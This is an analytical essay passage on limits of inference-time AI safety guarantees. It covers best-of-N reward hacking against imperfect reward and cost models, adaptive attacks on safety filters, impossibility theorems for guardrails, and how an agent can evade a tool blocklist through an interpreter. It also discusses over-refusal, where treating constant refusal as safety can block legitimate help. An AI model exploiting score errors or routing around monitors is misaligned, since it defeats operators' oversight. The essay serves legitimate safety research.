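Theorems about safety scores limit the first term. A hard or almost-sure constraint makes it zero, but the second term remains, so an almost-sure guarantee about a learned score can at best limit how often harm occurs. The second term is zero only if the checker never misses a violation, as with a correct program that checks for valid JSON. For a limit on expected cost, the corresponding term is the average amount by which the score understates the true cost.

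The second term depends on what the steered decoder produces, but developers often test a classifier on ordinary replies. If steering never makes a reply more than $M$ times as likely as under the reference model, it can multiply the rate of missed harm by at most $M$. For best-of-N, $M$ is $N$. In the example, the reference model's rate of missed harm is 5%, so the bound for best-of-10 is 50%, compared with a true rate of 40%. For best-of-100, the bound is 500%, so it doesn't limit the rate.

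An operator can also measure the second term directly by having people label replies from the finished decoder. If they find no missed harm in 1,000 replies to independent prompts, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%, by the usual calculation for a failure rate. But if the operator tested one draw per prompt and later switches to best-of-16, the limit these data support rises 16-fold, to 4.8%. Both limits assume that the labels are correct.

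The error rates that developers do report are not reassuring. Nearly one in ten replies that passed SITAlign's threshold may have been harmful, and the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer shows that the rate can be much higher when someone searches for errors.

### How much damage best-of-N can do

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how an imperfect reward model limits best-of-N. They measure its quality by the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ between learned and true rewards on replies from the reference model. They then compare best-of-N with some better policy $\pi^*$. If $N$ is large enough, best-of-N's average true reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

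$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. $C$ measures coverage, and it is large if the reference model rarely writes the replies that are likely under $\pi^*$. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good reply, but the second term grows because they are also more likely to include a reply that the reward model scores far too high.

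The average error can be small even when such a reply exists. Suppose 99% of replies have a true reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0.1, but the reward model gives them 0.6. The root mean squared error $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05, yet best-of-100 still returns an overrated reply 63% of the time, and average true reward falls from about 0.50 to 0.25.

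Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable for best-of-N. For any $N$ above a constant, some combination of model and rewards makes the shortfall about as large as the second term, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the ideal $N$, the shortfall can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$ and other factors are ignored, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001. They also prove that, for every method that works from samples and scores, the shortfall is in some cases at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however much computation the operator uses.

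Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring success with the win rate, which is how often the decoder's reply is truly better than a reply from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ by how often it ranks two reference replies wrongly. Best-of-N then falls short by at most about $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$, plus a term for good replies that the reference model rarely writes. No method can improve on best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ by more than a logarithmic factor.

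Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons and have no natural numerical scale. This is reasonable for judging helpfulness or style, but for safety it leaves out how bad a reply is. A reply with instructions that get someone killed counts as one lost comparison, the same as a reply with a slightly clumsy sentence. They explain that the earlier lower bounds relied on rare replies with extreme rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. But safety guarantees are largely meant to cover rare and extreme replies. The main problem also remains in their analysis, since best-of-N still gets worse if $N$ is too large.

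### When the decline starts

If true quality always rose to a single peak and then fell, an operator could increase $N$ until quality started to drop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-N and any bounded, non-negative true reward.

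As stated, it is false. Rank all replies by their learned score and suppose that they are truly good or bad as follows.

- The lowest 90% are good.
- The next 9% are bad.
- The next 0.99% are good.
- The top 0.01% are bad.

Best-of-N returns a good reply with probability $0.9^N-0.99^N+0.9999^N$. This is 91% for $N=1$, 29% for $N=25$, 94% for $N=500$ and 37% for $N=10{,}000$, so quality falls, rises and then falls again. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the learned score rises. That condition may often be roughly met, but an operator who sees quality improving at $N=500$ can't infer that it won't fall again at larger $N$.

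The error also affects HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing $N$ or the strength of soft best-of-N. HedgeTune looks for the point where average true reward stops changing, which could be a low point or a minor peak. It also needs true rewards for a calibration sample. For harm, those would have to come from people or a more reliable judge, and an operator who had such a judge could also use it to test the decoder.

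### A filter under heavy search

The closest experiment to the filter in the example uses simulated robots instead of text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control model proposes $N$ short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts how safe and how useful each would be. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, then tested the chosen movements in an accurate copy to see which ones actually broke a safety rule, for example by touching a simulated human hand.

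A robot can break a rule in two ways. If the simulator predicts the violation but the robot makes the movement anyway because it is useful enough, the problem is with the weights. If the simulator fails to predict the violation, no selection method based on its predictions can correct the error. To isolate this second problem, Khattar and colleagues discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the most useful of the rest. With random errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, the number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 at $N=5$ to 161 at $N=75$.

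Some of that rise may come from which decisions are counted. At $N=5$, no candidate passed the filter at 268 decisions, and the count leaves these out. At $N=75$, at least one candidate always passed, so the count includes situations that may have been more dangerous to begin with.

These runs combined safety and usefulness with equal weights instead of filtering. Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, more search slightly reduced the share of runs with a violation, from 10.3% at $N=1$ to 9.1% at $N=75$. An accurate simulator would have reduced it to 4.5%. The errors removed most of the benefit of searching, but searching more did not usually make the robot more dangerous.

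Some results reversed the average trend. In the hardest tasks near people, with a simulator that exaggerated the robot's response to commands, violations rose from 10% at $N=30$ to 18% at $N=75$. Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence, but a larger set of runs showed a similar rise from 13% to 20%.

### What the remedies can fix

Most remedies limit how strongly the decoder favours high scores. Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ replies and returning one at random from the top $1/M$ of them. For large $N$, no reply becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was without this selection, so the operator can keep increasing $N$ without making the decoder favour high scores more strongly.

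Huang, Block and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which multiplies each reference probability by

$$\max\left(0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and $\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor grows linearly with the score, whereas the factor in a tilt grows exponentially. The method estimates $\lambda(x)$ from one set of draws and then uses rejection sampling. For a fixed $\beta$, its performance guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows, and with the right $\beta$ it achieves the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$.

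The next table applies both remedies to the replies that pass the faulty filter, with enough draws for the sampling error to be negligible.

| How the decoder chooses among passed replies | D's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.9% |
| At random from the top half | 11.8% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 1 | 14.9% |
| At random from the top tenth | 58.8% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.1 | 64.7% |
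| The highest reward | almost 100% |

Both remedies stop D's share from climbing towards 100%, but neither can get it below the 5.9% that the filter lets through. D is the most helpful reply that passes, so any rule that prefers helpful replies makes D more common. To go below 5.9%, the decoder needs new information about which replies the cost model scores wrongly.

One possible source is how unusual a reply looks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B and up to 512 candidates per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

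| Test | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helped. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems outside the reward model's training distribution, heavy search with the reward model reduced accuracy to almost zero, and ignoring the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty improves on best-of-N, but only for a linear reward and under what they call somewhat strong assumptions.

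A harmful reply is not necessarily unusual. The reference model writes D once in every 20 replies, so D would probably look typical and get a small penalty. The method is more promising against strange text that exploits the reward model.

A better reward model can matter more than a better selection rule. Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 8,192 candidates from the small model Phi-3-Mini for each GSM8K problem. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unsteered model, while InferenceTimePessimism increased it by 0.9%. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, both methods increased accuracy by more than 12%, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because that method used its best $\beta$, while $N$ was fixed. Sriraman and Block report that best-of-N with a tuned $N$ mostly did better in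 practice, in either accuracy or the number of samples needed.

In the robot experiments, choosing at random with a preference for high scores reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with one kind of simulator error and from 9.5% to 7.2% with another. Khattar and colleagues also tried refitting the weights on safety and usefulness to maximise average true reward. When the predicted positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was exactly zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. Dropping an unreliable safety score can therefore increase violations even when it maximises average reward.

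### Judging a method by its own score

In the first table, the cost model's scores show no harm for any filtered decoder, even the one that is harmful 99.4% of the time. An evaluation that uses the filter's own score would give that decoder a perfect result. Such an evaluation can show that the search works, as the reward gains of ARGS do, but it can't detect the errors in the score that the search exploits. The main results of InferenceGuard and BarrierSteer have this limitation.

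When a separate judge scored some of the methods, their advantages tended to shrink, as with RMOD and LARA. Those judges were also language models, and a judge trained on similar data could miss the same harmful replies that the safety score misses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* has this problem even in its more realistic experiment, where the "true" reward comes from AlpacaRM, another learned reward model.

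The clearest evidence about over-optimisation comes from mathematics, where an answer key settles whether a reply is correct, and from simulators that record every collision. Harm has no answer key, so the closest substitute is for people who don't see the safety score to label a random sample of the decoder's final replies, including those that the score passed. They also need to label replies to attacks on the complete decoder, since these are the most likely to contain errors that the score misses.

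The steered models were also small and fairly old. The main tests of InferenceGuard, LARA, RMOD and BarrierSteer used models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. PARM steered a model with 65 billion parameters, but that model was from 2023. A 2026 paper on over-optimisation by Yu and colleagues still steered a 2024 model with 3 billion parameters. The experiments on trained reward models in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* paired a model of 1.4 billion parameters with reward models of 44 million.

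Results from these models may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026. A better-trained model may write harmful replies so rarely that even a poor filter misses very few. But a more capable model can also write harmful text that is both subtler and more useful to the person asking, the combination that made D so common. The inequality for true harm applies to a model of any size, but its second term must be measured again for each new model, safety score and search method.

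## Do impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee?

Testing can put an upper bound on a decoder's rate of harm, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Several recent papers argue that a perfect filter is impossible, and their theorems do rule out one kind of guarantee. For sufficiently general tasks, no checker can block every harmful output and pass every harmless one. A decoder that always refuses avoids this limit because it doesn't have to pass harmless outputs. The theorems therefore rule out guaranteed safety only for a decoder that must also be useful on sufficiently general tasks.

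### The claimed floor of harm

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that some harm remains when a limited filter chooses among a steered model's replies. They call steering support-preserving if every reply that the reference model can produce stays possible. A bounded filter $F$ may query the steered model at most $q$ times for each prompt, for example by sampling replies, before it returns one. Its harmful rate is

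$$\rho(F)=\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim F(\cdot\mid x)}\left[y\text{ is harmful}\right].$$

Their main proposition states that if the steered model can give harmful replies, then for each budget $q$ there is a number $c_q>0$ such that every filter with that budget has $\rho(F)\ge c_q$.

As stated, this is false. The definition doesn't exclude a filter that ignores the model and always returns a fixed refusal, which has a harmful rate of zero. The proposition becomes true if the filter has to return one of $q$ independently sampled replies. As with best-of-N, its reply is then harmful whenever all the samples are, so

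$$\rho(F)\ge\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[p(x)^q\right],$$

where $p(x)$ is the steered model's rate of harmful replies to prompt $x$. This bound is positive for every $q$, but it isn't a floor. With $p=0.2$, it drops from 20% for one sample to 0.16% for four, and it continues towards zero. It levels off above zero only if the model always answers some share of the prompts harmfully.

The paper's four theorems, which come only with proof sketches, don't establish a lower bound that still holds at larger budgets either. Theorem 1 restates that finite reweighting keeps every harmful reply possible, so it doesn't cover decoders that remove replies. Theorem 2 assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It compares a filter's output with the ideal distribution, which is the reference distribution restricted to harmless replies. For some models,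 no efficient black-box filter can bring the average total variation distance between the two below a fixed constant.

That distance does not measure how often a decoder gives harmful replies. In the four-reply example, the ideal distribution is 62.5% A and 37.5% B. A decoder that always gives the refusal A is at a distance of 0.375 from this distribution, yet it never gives a harmful reply. The theorem shows that it is hard to remove harm while keeping everything else the model does.

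Cryptographic arguments of this kind go back to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). Its main theorem is that for some models, possibly contrived ones, any filter that passes innocent prompts and runs much faster than the model will fail to reliably detect harmful prompts.

Theorem 3 covers filters that access the model only through $m$ statistical queries, which return approximate averages. For some class of harmful events, the harmful rate is at least proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complex the class is. This bound also shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. The proof sketch has $m/d$ where the theorem has $d/m$. Theorem 4 only combines the other three.

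### More filtering, less harm

Dutt and colleagues tested several filters on cybersecurity prompts and on unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The simplest filter sampled replies and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. Another also used length and signs of confidence, and a third used some of its queries to set a risk threshold. A keyword rule then labelled the returned reply harmful or harmless.

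The table gives the share of harmful replies with the simplest filter, which did best of these. The last column shows what that share would have been at 64 queries if each fourfold increase in queries had kept reducing it by the same proportion.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries | 64 queries at the earlier rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% | 22.9% |
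| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% | 13.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% | 8.5% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rates level off above zero. The smallest model's results fit that conclusion fairly well, but the largest model's result at 64 queries is close to the value predicted by a curve that eventually reaches zero. All nine reported combinations of model and filter still improved by two or three percentage points between 16 and 64 queries.

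If there is a floor, the filters' design could explain it. They had to return one of the model's replies, so they couldn't help with a prompt the model always answered harmfully. Their keyword scores also missed harmful instructions inside educational material or next to a disclaimer. A filter that applied the final keyword rule and replaced every flagged reply with a refusal would have had a measured rate of zero, even if it still let some harmful replies through.

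A more elaborate filter, which also looked for attack patterns and had the model criticise its own replies, didn't reach zero either. In a small comparison, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all gave some harmful replies even under the best of three defences. Dutt and colleagues present the floors as evidence of remaining risk in the settings they tested. They don't claim that every method has such a floor, or that alignment is impossible.

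### Programs that no rulebook can certify

When a model's reply is a computer program, a gatekeeper may have to judge everything the program could do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers programs written in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. A rulebook can classify a program only if there is a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check. Pérez-Acle asks whether a rulebook can have certificates for every program in a category and for none outside it.

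| Rule | Can it certify every violation? | Can it certify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever the value of a secret | no | no |
| Eventually answer every input | no | no |

To certify that a program violates the first rule, it is enough to give the step at which it performs the forbidden action. Certifying compliance is harder. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it without output, then performs the forbidden action if the computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that certified every safe program could therefore confirm, for every computation that runs forever, that it never finishes. Turing's work on the halting problem rules that out.

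For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete files if it finds one. Certifying that the program never deletes files would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem.

The secrecy rule fails in both directions. If a program has published a number for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other, the difference may reveal the secret, or the second run may just be slower. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover a whole category of visible behaviour only if a finite record settles each case permanently. A rule that a program must publish a signed statement before it acts can meet this condition, but rules of the form "never" or "always eventually" can't.

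A sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. For every sound rulebook of $n$ bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about $n$ bits that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't have such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. It also does nothing useful, so a gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting it. A sound rulebook fails to certify infinitely many other safe programs, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone would want to run them.

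A time limit of $T$ steps makes safety decidable, because a checker can run the program for $T$ steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. For any checker, Pérez-Acle builds a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". The checker is therefore wrong about this program whenever its verdict arrives early enough before the limit. By the same argument, an always-correct checker for programs with 100 bits of memory needs on the order of $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ steps in the worst case.

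Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, testing the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and testing the first 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

Programs built to defeat a particular checker gave the opposite result. At every time limit, seven of the eight checkers were wrong about the program built to defeat them, and only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right. One of the seven rejected every program, so it never let a harmful one through, but it counts as wrong because the program built to defeat it was harmless.

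### Bounded replies and unbounded agents

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply similar reasoning to text. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted strings.

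The theorem doesn't apply to a decoder with a maximum reply length, because any finite set of replies is decidable. The obstacle there is still that harm has no precise definition.

An agent that can run programs and store the results has fewer restrictions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while allowing all others. A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if it includes an interpreter, which runs code that the agent supplies. For example, an automaton that blocks the `rm` command doesn't prevent a permitted Python interpreter from running a script that deletes files.

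Franco and Gershenson prove that every certification method fails to certify some safe agent, which is weaker than their claim that safety can't be certified. In one of their proofs, the safe agent keeps requesting the same harmless tool and would request a dangerous one only if the method certified it.

An agent's safety becomes decidable when its memory, values and running time have finite limits and an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs. Checking it can still take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case. If an agent remembers its last ten results, each with 256 possible values, a checker that can only query the agent needs about $1.2\times10^{24}$ queries to be right about every such agent. Even if the checker can read the agent's full description, the general problem remains PSPACE-complete for some agents, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist.

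Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to chatbots that lead people to cause harm, and say this is impossible to verify. Amer and colleagues are more careful. Their corresponding theorem assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that it is "not a theorem about persuasion".

Checking actions can also be easier than checking programs. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block a specified set of harmful actions if and only if it sees every action and can stop it in time. In the Python example, the monitor would have to watch for the file deletions themselves, because the tool's name doesn't indicate whether files will be deleted.

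The paper by Ball and colleagues appeared at ICLR in 2026. The papers by Dutt and colleagues, Pérez-Acle, Franco and Gershenson, and Amer and colleagues are preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

### What a cautious checker can still certify

A checker may reject some safe outputs and still be sound. Operating systems already use a checker like this for eBPF programs, which are small extensions to the system's core. It admits only the programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes the general condition. Let $P$ be the set of permitted programs and $O$ the set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set $A$ whose membership it can decide, with

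$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

If the gatekeeper has no obligation to admit anything, $A$ can be empty, which is the program equivalent of refusing every request.

An approved list works the same way for text. Suppose a bank's decoder can return only answers from a list of 500 that staff have reviewed. If each answer is safe in reply to any question, the decoder is certifiably safe for every prompt, including jailbreaks. The staff would have to leave out answers such as "Yes", which are safe for some questions and harmful for others. The decoder also couldn't help with questions that nobody had anticipated.

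In Pérez-Acle's tests, sound methods made no mistakes on 483,641 short programs, but the share they certified depended on the rule. They certified 98.2% of the programs for the forbidden-action rule and only 42.6% of those with a known answer for the secrecy rule. In a separate test on small finite models, the simplest sound check rejected any model that contained the forbidden action at all. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. An exact check was possible for these models, so the other safe models were rejected because the simple check was too crude.

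In theory, a guard can stop every forbidden output and rarely block a permitted one, even if no algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Amer and colleagues show this for any fixed distribution of outputs. A finite list can cover as much of the distribution's probability as an operator wants, short of all of it. A guard that passes only the permitted strings on that list is sound and rarely blocks a permitted output. But their argument only shows that this guard exists. To build it, someone would have to know which listed strings are permitted. An attacker can also cause outputs that are rare under the distribution.

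Blocking can itself do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a guard may block a warning or a remedy, so a policy based only on what gets through can't establish that the whole system is safe. They also argue against assuming that over-cautious errors are harmless, which is a reasonable objection to treating constant refusal as complete safety.

Finding a useful output that obeys a rule can also be hard even if the rule is simple. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) considers the rule that a binary string must have an even number of ones. It proves that, for some models, a decoder that can't check partial outputs needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the string. The proof uses a model with one hidden string, and a query reveals nothing unless it matches that string exactly. For other rules, generation is NP-hard even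 though a program can quickly check any finished output. These results also concern the worst case, and a decoder that may refuse doesn't have to solve the problem to stay safe.

### The reply from advocates of verified AI

Undecidability rules out a method that decides whether any given program is safe, but someone can still prove that a particular program is safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that one finite proof can cover infinitely many runs, as the proofs behind verified software do. Some safe programs have no proof in a given formal theory, so the search for one may fail. A proof protects a deployed system only if the verifier is sound and the system matches the model in the proof.

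The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches based on guarantees of this kind. Critics have taken these to mean proofs that complex software will never fail in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñe calls this reading unfair, because the safety specification may itself involve probabilities of harm. Proving that failure is unlikely is a more realistic goal, but such a proof depends on how well the model behind it predicts the real world.

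The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach at greater length, and drew further objections. Many such proofs rely on a sound over-approximation, a description that covers everything a system could do and perhaps some things it couldn't. If the description is too broad, the proof fails even for a safe system. In the discussion of the post, one critic called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". In a comment on the post, a critic asked how a specification could rule out exploiting human psychology. If the answer was to restrict AI systems to formally verifiable tasks, the critic wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks represent. The impossibility theorems can't supply that estimate, because they don't measure how many of the outputs a sound checker rejects are both safe and needed.
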